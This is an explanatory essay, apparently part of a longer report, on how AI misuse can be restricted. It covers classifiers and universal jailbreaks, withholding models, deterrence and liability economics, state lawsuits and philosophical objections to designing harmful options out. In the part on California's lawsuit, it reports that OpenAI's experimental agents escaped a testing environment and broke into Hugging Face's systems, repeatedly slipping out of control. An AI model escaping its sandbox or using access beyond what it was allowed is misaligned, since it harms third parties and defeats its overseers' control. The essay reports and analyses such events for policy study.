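Developers can also leave an ability in the model and restrict its use with trained refusals and classifiers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an example. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic sells it to the public with classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model answers it. Approved security organisations get Mythos 5, with the hacking classifiers lifted.

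In tests where nobody tried to get around them, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a general way of getting past the safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aims to raise the cost of unsafe uses by making bypasses "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before people use them at scale.

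AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the second model as in the first. According to the UK government, the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

Several hours is a long time for someone acting on impulse, but a criminal group could easily pay a specialist for a day. The figure also covers only particular models and one kind of misuse, so we can't assume that every safeguard has improved 40-fold. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences.

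A developer that hosts its own model can strengthen the safeguards after someone gets past them. Anthropic keeps the traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. A method that gets past the classifiers may therefore stop working the next week. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix safeguards this way after releasing the weights, and AISI calls these models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse".

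### Withholding a model or vetting its users

A developer can also withhold a model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces the practice to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November. By then, the feared harms had not appeared, and comparable models were already available elsewhere. Companies later preferred to release models with safeguards.

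Anthropic returned to withholding in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Amodei may have been counting from before the April announcement.

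In November, Anthropic again held models back, pausing the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until its misuse classifiers improved. Its chief executive described the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), alongside proposals for AI legislation. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

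In the same essay, Anthropic's CEO announced a separate delay of at least six weeks before the company would begin pretraining its next model. Unlike the pause on releases, which keeps finished models from the public, this delay postpones the creation of a more capable model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers.

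While a developer keeps a model to itself and nobody steals it, outsiders can't use it, however determined or rich they are. In that sense, withholding a model comes closer to making misuse by outsiders impossible than any filter does. But this protection lasts only until another company builds a model as good, and Amodei writes that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

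### Impossible for whom, and for how long

The tools compare like this:

| Tool | What happens to the ability | Who is stopped | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Largely gone | People who can neither retrain the model nor supply the missing information | Retraining, or the information in a prompt |
| Unlearning | Hidden | Most users of a hosted model | A little retraining, sometimes a reworded question |
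| Deleting a reserved part | Largely gone from the stripped copy | The same people as with filtering | Retraining, information in a prompt, or access to the full copy |
| Refusals and filters | Guarded | Casual users, and experts for a time | A successful jailbreak, or control of the weights |
| Withholding the model | Intact but out of reach | Everyone without access | Release, theft or an equally good rival |

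By the strict test of pure negative liberty, hardly any of these tools removes an option for everyone. Withholding does, but only for a few months and only for things that no other available model can do. The other tools mostly make unsafe uses harder, sometimes much harder. Several hours of expert work may be practically impossible for a beginner with no money or training, but it would be easy for a government laboratory.

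Filtering training data is most effective at stopping beginners, who would gain most from an AI tutor. To undo the filtering, someone needs relevant text and the knowledge to judge its quality, and a person with that knowledge probably needs the model's help less. But with an open-weight model, only one person has to do the retraining. If an expert restores the capability and publishes the result, every beginner can download it with little effort. Someone who gets past the filters on a hosted model can publish the method too, but the developer can then block it.

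These costs also fall over time. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June at less than half the price of its preview model from April. O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models about six to twelve months behind the best closed ones in 2025, so a model that one company withholds today may have a freely downloadable equal in about a year. If restoring a missing capability cost $100 million today and the cost halved every year, it would fall below $1 million in seven years, which many criminal groups could afford.

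Governments could slow this down by requiring every developer to leave out the same material, or by keeping the necessary hardware scarce, as chip export controls are meant to do. Users who found that one model lacked the knowledge they wanted would then have fewer alternatives. But new rules could not recall the unfiltered open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

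## How penalties, liability and prices deter, and when they fail

For open-weight models already in circulation, the main way left to discourage misuse is to make it costly. Economists treat a penalty as the price of an illegal act. It deters if

*chance of getting caught × penalty > gain.*

FindLaw traces the basic formula for fines to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The economist Gary Becker founded the modern theory of deterrence in 1968.

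Suppose a fraudster expects to make $10,000 from letters that a chatbot helps to write, and the police catch one such fraudster in ten. To deter the fraud, the fine has to be above $100,000, because a 10% chance of losing $100,000 costs $10,000 on average. But if the fraudster owns only $20,000, a fine above that amount deters no better than a fine of $20,000, because the fraudster can't pay more. The expected loss is then at most $2,000, so the fraud is still worth at least $8,000 on average.

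### Offenders who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) uses the legal term *judgment-proof* for anyone who cannot fully pay what a court says they owe, even with insurance, and points out that companies can be judgment-proof too. According to Shavell (2005), people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do have too little to lose, so they engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care when they do.

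The state can threaten the fraudster with prison, which can deter even people who have no money to lose. It can also catch more offenders. If the fraudster stands to gain $10,000 and would lose $20,000 if caught, the chance of getting caught has to be above 50% to deter him. A company that hosts its own model can help raise that chance by logging requests and linking them to an account. If the logs raise it from 10% to 60%, the expected loss rises from $2,000 to $12,000, which is more than the fraud brings in. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model at home, the company has no logs of what he does. If the chance of getting caught then falls to 2%, the fine would have to exceed $500,000, even for an offender rich enough to pay it.

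Real offenders don't seem to follow the formula, in which doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of getting caught. David Roodman reviewed about three dozen studies of imprisonment and concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Roodman Replication*, 2017). He also reanalysed eight of the studies and found serious problems with the methods of seven, so this literature deserves some caution. Still, it gives little reason to hope that very long sentences can make up for poor detection.

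Severe penalties can also push people towards something worse. Katyal (1997), in *Deterrence's Difficulty*, compares crimes to tea and coffee: when the price of one rises, some people switch to the other. Katyal suggests that harsh American penalties for crack cocaine may have increased the use and sale of heroin. In the same way, heavy penalties for misusing hosted chatbots could drive people to open-weight models, where they are harder to catch. (A block on the hosted chatbot could do this too.)

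The relative size of penalties also matters. Katyal quotes the economist George Stigler's remark that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If asking a chatbot how to make a poison carried a life sentence, someone who had already asked would have little left to lose by making it.

### Suing after the harm or regulating before it

A government that wants to make harmful conduct costly can let victims sue afterwards, which lawyers call *liability*. Or it can set safety rules in advance and enforce them even if nobody gets hurt. An order to remove a capability is a strict safety rule of this kind. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four factors:

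- **Knowledge.** If the people running a risk understand it better than a regulator does, liability works well, because it leaves the decision to them and makes them pay for getting it wrong.
- **Ability to pay.** If they could not pay for the harm, liability deters too little, and a rule set in advance is better.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them, liability again deters too little.
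- **Administrative costs.** Courts are expensive, but they only have work to do when something goes wrong. A regulator has to check everyone, including the careful.

Liability suits individual misuse of AI in one respect, because users know better than any regulator what their requests are for. But it is weakest against individuals who could do the most damage, since users often can't pay for serious harm and may be anonymous. Suing is also slow. xAI's lawsuit against one Grok user in July 2026 came six months after Grok had been producing thousands of sexualised pictures an hour.

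Liability works better against negligent developers. They know their models better than outsiders do, and large developers can pay for most accidents. But a company whose computer systems fail after an attack may never learn which AI model, if any, wrote the malicious code. A disaster that killed thousands of people could also cost more than even a rich developer owns.

A regulator can also err by requiring too little or too much. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that, for this reason, neither liability nor regulation is always better and using both is generally best. A government could order AI developers to remove their models' ability to help make nerve agents, because nobody could pay for the damage, and leave a chatbot's bad tax advice to the courts.

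### Consent, compensation and prohibition

Liability also differs from a ban in what it allows people to do to one another. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) starts from the idea that when people's interests conflict, the state must decide whose should prevail. It may, for example, entitle one neighbour to silence or the other to make noise. The state must then decide how to protect that entitlement, and the paper describes three kinds of rule for doing so.

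Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they can take or destroy it without the holder's consent, as long as they pay a value set by a court or another public body. If an entitlement is *inalienable*, the holder cannot sell it. A house can fall under all three rules. Its owner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, has to accept compensation if the government takes the house for a public purpose, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

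An adult's control over sexual pictures of themselves fits the property rule. An actor can agree to such a picture for a fee, and anyone can refuse, whatever the offer. If victims could only sue for damages, they would in effect be protected only by a liability rule, and a rich stranger could make the picture without consent and pay afterwards. For a child, the entitlement is inalienable, because no one's consent makes the picture acceptable.

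Calabresi and Melamed think criminal penalties have to exceed the value of what was taken. If thieves only had to pay that value, they could turn any owner's property rule into a liability rule whenever they liked. Similarly, a fine for misusing AI that only equalled the estimated harm would let users choose to misuse it and pay for the damage.

A working filter enforces the property rule more firmly than a penalty does, because it stops the stranger from getting the picture at all. But a filter can't easily detect whether the person in a photograph has consented. X's block of 14 January covered revealing edits of all real people, including adults who wanted such pictures of themselves.

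For accidents, however, a liability rule makes sense because a developer can't ask permission in advance from everyone a model might harm. The rule lets the developer go ahead and pay for what goes wrong. This is adequate only if money can make up for the harm, and money can't compensate people who are killed.

### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defines a price as a payment for doing something that is allowed, and a sanction as a cost imposed for doing something that is forbidden. The distinction holds even when the amounts are the same. A driver who pays a parking fee has done nothing wrong, but one who pays a fine for parking in front of a fire station has, and would deserve a harsher penalty for doing it every day.

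Prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. If a company charges for every automated request to its chatbot, a user's bill rises steadily. If a law forbids more than 1,000 requests a day, the user faces a penalty only from request 1,001. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* explains that this sudden change helps keep most people within the limit, so setting the right limit matters more than setting the exact penalty. Some people will still treat the sanction as a price, discounted by their chance of avoiding punishment.

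A government needs to know how much harm an act does to set a good price on it, whereas a good sanction depends on knowing how much of the act to allow. A sanction is the better choice for sexual pictures of people who have not agreed to them, because the right amount is zero and the harm of each picture is very hard to put in dollars. A price would suit the electricity that AI companies use, since the goal is not to cut that use to zero.

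### The day-care experiment

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) examines what happens when a sanction looks too much like a price. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. The contract did not mention any penalty for lateness.

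For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for coming ten or more minutes late, and added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the 17th week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

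| Average late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. One popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made the extra time a service they could buy. The fine was also low compared with other prices in Israel at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75 shekels.

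Gneezy and Rustichini themselves put more weight on what the parents learned. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might expel their child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. This would also explain why they kept coming late after the fine was removed, since they had no new reason to expect anything worse.

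The result does not hold everywhere. In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. The town had consulted parents first and explained how lateness affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. But the study had no comparison group, and we can't tell which of these features mattered most.

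*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) also failed to reproduce the Israeli result. The study asked people recruited online how they would behave in similar situations. Fines reduced people's expected lateness, with very little sign of weakening their social motives, and expected lateness returned to its original level once the fines ended. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because people may not know how they would act, but it suggests that backfiring fines are unusual.

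None of these studies is about serious crime, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept every parent on time. A more cautious lesson for AI is that people can learn from a small, predictable charge what they will get away with. If a company charged users $5 for each forbidden request and did nothing else, users would learn that the company would not close their accounts or call the police. A rising penalty that ends with exclusion, as in Asnières, avoids giving that impression.

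### Leaving harmful options to the rich

Prices also favour people with money. Calabresi and Melamed mention a country that drafts everyone into the army but lets people buy their way out. X's paywall raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Being able to pay is a poor reason to let someone seriously harm another person, and the offender's wealth does not make the victim any better off.

Governments can answer part of this objection by scaling penalties to people's means, as Asnières did. Suppose the fine for an offence is 20% of what the offender owns, and the chance of getting caught is again 10%. Someone with $10 million faces a fine of $2 million and an expected loss of $200,000, which is enough to deter an act worth $10,000. Someone with $20,000 faces a fine of $4,000 and an expected loss of $400, which is too little to deter the same act.

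Scaling fines to an offender's means makes the sacrifice more equal and deters rich offenders, but it does nothing about judgment-proof offenders, who cannot pay. To deter them, the state still needs better detection or a penalty other than money.

Scaling fines to wealth also doesn't answer the objection that the option to do harm should not be for sale at all. A millionaire who would gladly give up 20% of a fortune to humiliate an enemy can still do it. Prison answers this objection better than any fine, since a rich prisoner can't pay someone else to serve the sentence. Removing the capability answers it too, as long as rich users can't pay someone to restore it.

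### When a developer's cost becomes a user's impossibility

So far, the person paying has mostly been the user. If the law puts the cost on the developer instead, users may lose the option altogether. Suppose a company's photo editor leads to so many abusive pictures that the company expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. A filter would cost it $3 million a year, including lost customers, and would cut the damages to $2 million. The company's best choice depends on how much the editor earns:

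| What the company does | Yearly profit if the editor earns $12 million | Yearly profit if the editor earns $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | $2 million | −$6 million |
| Adds the filter | $7 million | −$1 million |
| Removes the editor | $0 | $0 |

The company with the profitable editor adds a filter, which most of its users hardly notice. The other company removes its editor, although no court ordered it to, and even customers who only wanted to brighten their holiday photographs lose access. If every developer faced the same damages and removed its editor, the effect would be close to what Rich calls an impossibility structure, even if the legislature had only wanted victims to get compensation.

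The company counts what the editor earns but ignores any value to users beyond what they pay. An editor that earns $4 million might be worth $20 million to its users. Liability can therefore lead companies to remove features worth keeping, especially free or cheap ones.

American states are now using this kind of pressure. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and treated ChatGPT as a defective product. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. Florida is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

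On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI over design choices that they say exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

In many states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A rival's safeguard can help to prove this. Reuters found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused nearly all the requests that Grok carried out, which is the sort of evidence a victim's lawyer would want. One company's decision to block a use can thus make it legally risky for others to allow it.

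A safety law can also lead companies to withdraw a product from some users by making it more expensive to serve them. In September 2026, California passed Adam's Law, which covers *companion chatbots*, designed to keep up a relationship with the user. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) lists the duties of companies that admit children. They have to assess the risks, prepare for users who talk about suicide, and by default limit a child to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. A company can avoid most of these duties by keeping children out, and some small companies may find that cheaper. A 15-year-old would then lose access to the chatbot because the law had raised the company's costs.

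Protections for children can also restrict adults. A company that doesn't want to check ages can apply the children's protections to everyone, but it may then relax a user's default settings only if it actually knows the user is not a child.

### Penalties and lawsuits against developers

SB 53, California's main law on the most advanced models, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, its fuller duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as harm to 50 or more people, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. A company that breaks its own plan can be fined, and the law as passed in 2025 capped the fine at $1 million per violation.

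A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The law may do more by raising the chance of getting caught, because it protects employees who report dangers and gives the state information it would otherwise lack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

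SB 53 mostly penalizes developers for breaking their promises or failing to file reports, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. The law does not require developers to compensate victims. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The suit concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's lawyers say the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered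 the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) in mid-November. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 together, which would hardly deter them. If the court instead counted one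 violation for each of a million customers who had read misleading claims about safety, they would owe $5 billion.

California's other demands could matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes such as monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Under such an order, OpenAI could no longer just pay for each accident and carry on as before.

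OpenAI's leaders prefer to compare AI with cars. In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they argue that societies made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without trying to stop people from driving. The comparison is fair for many everyday uses of AI. But traffic laws deter partly because cars have number plates and most drivers have to carry insurance, while a person running an open-weight model at home has neither.

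Ordinary liability also works poorly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, or that left no court able to make the company pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. This would change how American courts normally use such damages.

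Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $1 million. The release also carries a 1% chance of a related accident costing $10 million. If the smaller accident happened, the court would make the developer pay $100 million on top of the $10 million owed to the victims. A 1% chance of paying $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million, so the developer would face the expected cost of the disaster before it happened.

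The court would have to guess the one-in-a-million figure, and if the true chance were one in 10,000, the extra damages should be $10 billion. The approach also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and with an engineered virus there might not be one.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, since a small company could not pay $110 million. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that compulsory insurance encourages people to take care if insurers can observe their precautions, but can make them less careful if insurers can't. For AI, insurers would need to inspect a company's testing and security, and might refuse to cover a model they could not assess. The developer could not legally release the model without cover, however much its users wanted it, so the refusal would act as a ban instead of just making the release more expensive.

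## Whether removal disrespects people's choices or puts them in another's power

Even a heavy fine leaves people to decide whether to obey the law. Some legal philosophers think that taking this decision away treats people as hazards instead of adults who can follow a rule, even if it prevents the same harm as a fine would. Others worry more about the power it gives whoever takes the decision away.

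### The agency argument

In December 2018, someone saw a drone near the airfield at London's Gatwick, and the airport closed for two days. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes two responses. The British government widened the zone around airports in which flying a drone is illegal, and promised the police new powers. Others wanted a technology that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone there. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the second approach *technological management*, which means regulating by designing out an action so that people can't do it, instead of making a rule about what they ought to do.

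The case against technological management goes like this:

1. Respecting people means treating them as able to understand reasons and act on them.
2. Lawmakers who forbid an act and attach a penalty to it treat people this way.
3. Lawmakers or companies that make the act impossible do not.
4. So making an act impossible needs a stronger justification than forbidding and punishing it.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a well-known defence of the claim about penalties in essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), where he described the criminal law as a "choosing system". The state announces in advance the penalty for each offence, and people decide whether to commit it and risk punishment. They can predict when the state will punish them, and their own choices help determine whether it does. Hart thought this explained why courts excuse people who did harm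 by accident or while insane, since those people had no fair chance to choose.

Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, argues that lawmakers have to assume the people they address can understand a rule, think about it and control what they do. Lucy could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year, but this would be pointless because trees can't do any of these things. Since rules depend on these abilities, lawmakers should publish their rules, make them clear and ask only for what people can actually do. An engineer who designs a car that can't exceed the speed limit doesn't have to assume any of this, or even that the driver knows there is a limit.

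In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) asks what a society would lose if it gave up rules entirely, and compares two imaginary communities. On the East Coast, regulators make rules that people sometimes break, while on the West Coast, well-meaning regulators have made every wrong act impossible by design. Even if both were equally safe, the East Coast would have an advantage because its citizens could argue about what the rules should be and choose to follow them. Brownsword thinks a *moral community* needs people who do the right thing for the right reason, and that the opportunity to do so is close to the essence of human dignity. But he admits he finds the choice between the two coasts puzzling.

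### Can we count the lost choices?

Lucy imagines a country that replaces most of its law on contracts, accidents and property with technology. Contracts execute automatically. Electronic boundaries called geofences keep people off other people's land. Self-driving cars and robot surgeons never make mistakes. Nobody can break a contract, trespass or drive carelessly.

It seems obvious that people there would exercise less agency if everything else stayed the same. Lucy uses "agency" to mean knowing about the world, thinking about how to act in it and controlling what one does.

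Lucy considers the objection that people might use the time they save for more fulfilling choices, as Marx hoped they would hunt in the morning and write criticism after dinner. Lucy thinks this is unlikely because the companies behind the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. Another objection is that the lost agency might pass to the machines, which observe their surroundings and act on them. Lucy accepts that machines can have a kind of agency but values them only as tools, so their gain would not make up for people's loss.

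The remaining objection is that nobody can count agency. Lucy answers with Steiner and Carter's method for measuring freedom, which lists the kinds of action a person could perform in combination. Suppose you can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from Z's premises and drink it, and walk away. A geofence keeps your neighbour out of Z's premises, so your neighbour can only walk down the street and walk away. You therefore have three opportunities for agency to your neighbour's two.

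This method makes sense, but it gives Lucy little support. The example leaves out Z, who can't drink the juice if someone else already has. The geofence takes one action away from your neighbour and protects one of Z's, so the total number of available actions may not change. If the misuse is deadly, the count even favours removal, because someone who dies in a nerve-agent attack loses every action they could still have taken. Stopping one act by one attacker could therefore save millions of acts by other people.

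Lucy also maintains that law and technological management differ in kind. But by Carter's count, a harsh and certain penalty takes away almost as many options as removal does, so the number of lost options can't be what makes removal disrespectful.

The argument therefore has to depend on the value of being able to choose, even for people who choose badly. Lucy accepts this, because technological management mostly removes opportunities to break the law.

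### Do penalties respect reason?

Hart's account makes the criminal law sound like a list of prison terms that people can weigh when deciding whether to commit a crime. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought this kind of deterrence failed to respect people. In lectures on the philosophy of right in the 1820s, he compared punishing people to frighten them with raising a stick at a dog. The dog backs away because it fears the stick, without learning why it should back away.

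Brownsword has a similar worry about technology that leaves people free to break the law but catches everyone who does. Nearly everyone would obey out of fear, and moral reasons would have little influence. By contrast, the ring in Plato's story of Gyges is a good test of character because it makes its wearer invisible, so the wearer can do wrong without getting caught.

This is a difficulty for the view that an AI company shows users more respect by logging their requests than by blocking them. If the company reported every offence and the police acted on every report, users could still misuse the model, but most would refrain because they feared punishment, as a dog does.

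Defenders of penalties can reply that a criminal conviction also expresses a judgement that the act was wrong, and people who agree with that judgement don't need the threat. Hegel himself thought that deserved punishment honours offenders as rational beings, because it holds them responsible for what they did. So a penalty that comes with a justification can respect people's ability to reason in a way that a bare threat does not.

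But developers can give reasons too. A company can make its chatbot decline to produce a sexual picture of a stranger and explain that the stranger hasn't agreed to it. The law against such pictures also stays in force, so lawmakers still address everyone, including people who could make the picture with other software. The agency argument is much stronger against a regulator who removes an option secretly and has no rule against the act. Brownsword points out that West Coast regulators could solve a problem without the public knowing there had been one, which would leave people no chance to learn what is wrong or to object.

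### Locks, shields and tools

Few people feel insulted by a locked door, which keeps out honest visitors as well as thieves without implying that any particular visitor is a thief. If removing an option were disrespectful in itself, we would have to object to bank safes too. Lucy concedes that technological management is as old as fences and safes, and suggests that even the pyramids were an example.

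Lucy replies that computers now let regulators do this automatically and almost everywhere. This is a fair point, but it changes the complaint into an objection to a society in which thousands of small removals add up. Making a model useless for nerve agents would add very little to the total.

Brownsword also asks whether it matters if we take away an attacker's sword or give the victim a shield. Suppose everyone wore a light vest that made all blows harmless. Attackers could still decide whether to strike, a moral choice they would lose if their swords were taken away. But Brownsword sees a problem with the vests too, because someone who can't hurt anybody is no longer really choosing between right and wrong.

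A lock protects a potential victim, while removing an AI capability takes away a means of attack. Anthropic helped potential victims protect themselves when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to repair flaws in their software. Hackers could still attack the repaired systems, but with less chance of success. Where a good defence exists, the agency argument gives some reason to prefer it to removal. But no vest can protect a whole city from nerve gas, and nobody has a reliable way to stop people altering a photograph once its owner has posted it.

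Brownsword discusses a compromise in which regulators design out only the most serious threats to people's basic interests and leave the rest to ordinary law. Critics could object that this removes moral choice where it matters most. Brownsword considers the reverse, in which regulators would design out petty nuisances and leave serious crime as the test of character, but doubts that it would appeal to many people. Few people would probably agree to risk being the victim of a serious crime so that someone else's character could be tested, and Brownsword writes that there has to be life before there can be a moral life.

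Removing an ability from a model also leaves people's aims unchanged. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, distinguishes *freedom of choice*, the freedom to decide what to do, from *freedom of action*, the freedom to do it. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition a violent teenager called Alex to feel sick whenever he is about to hurt someone. Pugh thinks the prison chaplain is wrong to complain that Alex can no longer choose, since Alex can still decide to attack someone and only fails to carry it out. A treatment that changed his desires, so that he never made the decision, would take away his freedom of choice.

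A person whose chatbot can't help them make a poison is better off than Alex in this respect. They can still want to make it, decide to do so and look for another way, and their decision still shows what kind of person they are.

### The God Machine

Philosophers have also argued about a far more drastic removal, which would alter people's minds. The debate began with proposals to make people more moral through drugs or genetic changes. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) objects that such measures could take away the *freedom to fall*, a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes human beings as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that people can't choose to be good if they are unable to be bad, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." Like the defenders of the agency argument, he contrasts making immoral acts impossible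 with giving people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to do them.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, answered with a thought experiment about a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. The God Machine intervenes only when someone is about to do something as bad as murder, torture or rape, and makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves people free to steal small things.

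The pair argue that most people would lose nothing of moral importance. Someone who decides against murder for ordinary moral reasons deserves the same credit whether or not the machine is present, because it did not intervene. They also point out that the law already forbids these crimes. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their view that any loss is outweighed because "there are no victims suffering from serious crimes".

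Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accept that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break a law but can't defy the machine, but they think the horror of the crimes justifies this. Harris had objected that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller wrongs such as tax evasion, and that some lessons aren't worth the harm to victims.

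*Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) answers that losing an option can harm people who never try to use it. Suppose the government secretly cancels your passport, but you never travel, so you never find out. Or suppose the God Machine wipes out your Italian while you sleep, and you die before you next need to speak it. Harris is right that you have lost something in both cases. But the ability to travel or speak Italian is valuable, and it is much less clear that secretly losing the ability to torture a child makes anyone worse off.

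*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises another objection, that if the machine existed, nobody could justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from a terrible crime, because they could not tell whether the machine had intervened. This seems true, but people rarely expect praise for refraining from crimes such as murder.

Pugh thinks Harris's argument works best if it is about making a difference. With the machine running, there will be no murders whatever anyone decides, so a good decision no longer affects whether one happens. But victims of violence lose their chance to live well too, and the machine would protect that chance.

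Pugh adds that prisons already take away freedom of action, and that some countries keep dangerous offenders locked up after their sentences end, purely to prevent new crimes. Critics of the machine therefore have to argue that the freedom to fall is so valuable that it outweighs the lives the machine would save. But the more valuable that freedom is, the harder it becomes to defend ordinary measures that also restrict it.

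Anyone who thinks that removing nerve-agent chemistry from a model's training data offends human dignity faces the same dilemma, because they would have to explain why a laboratory may lock its chemical store without offending it too.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

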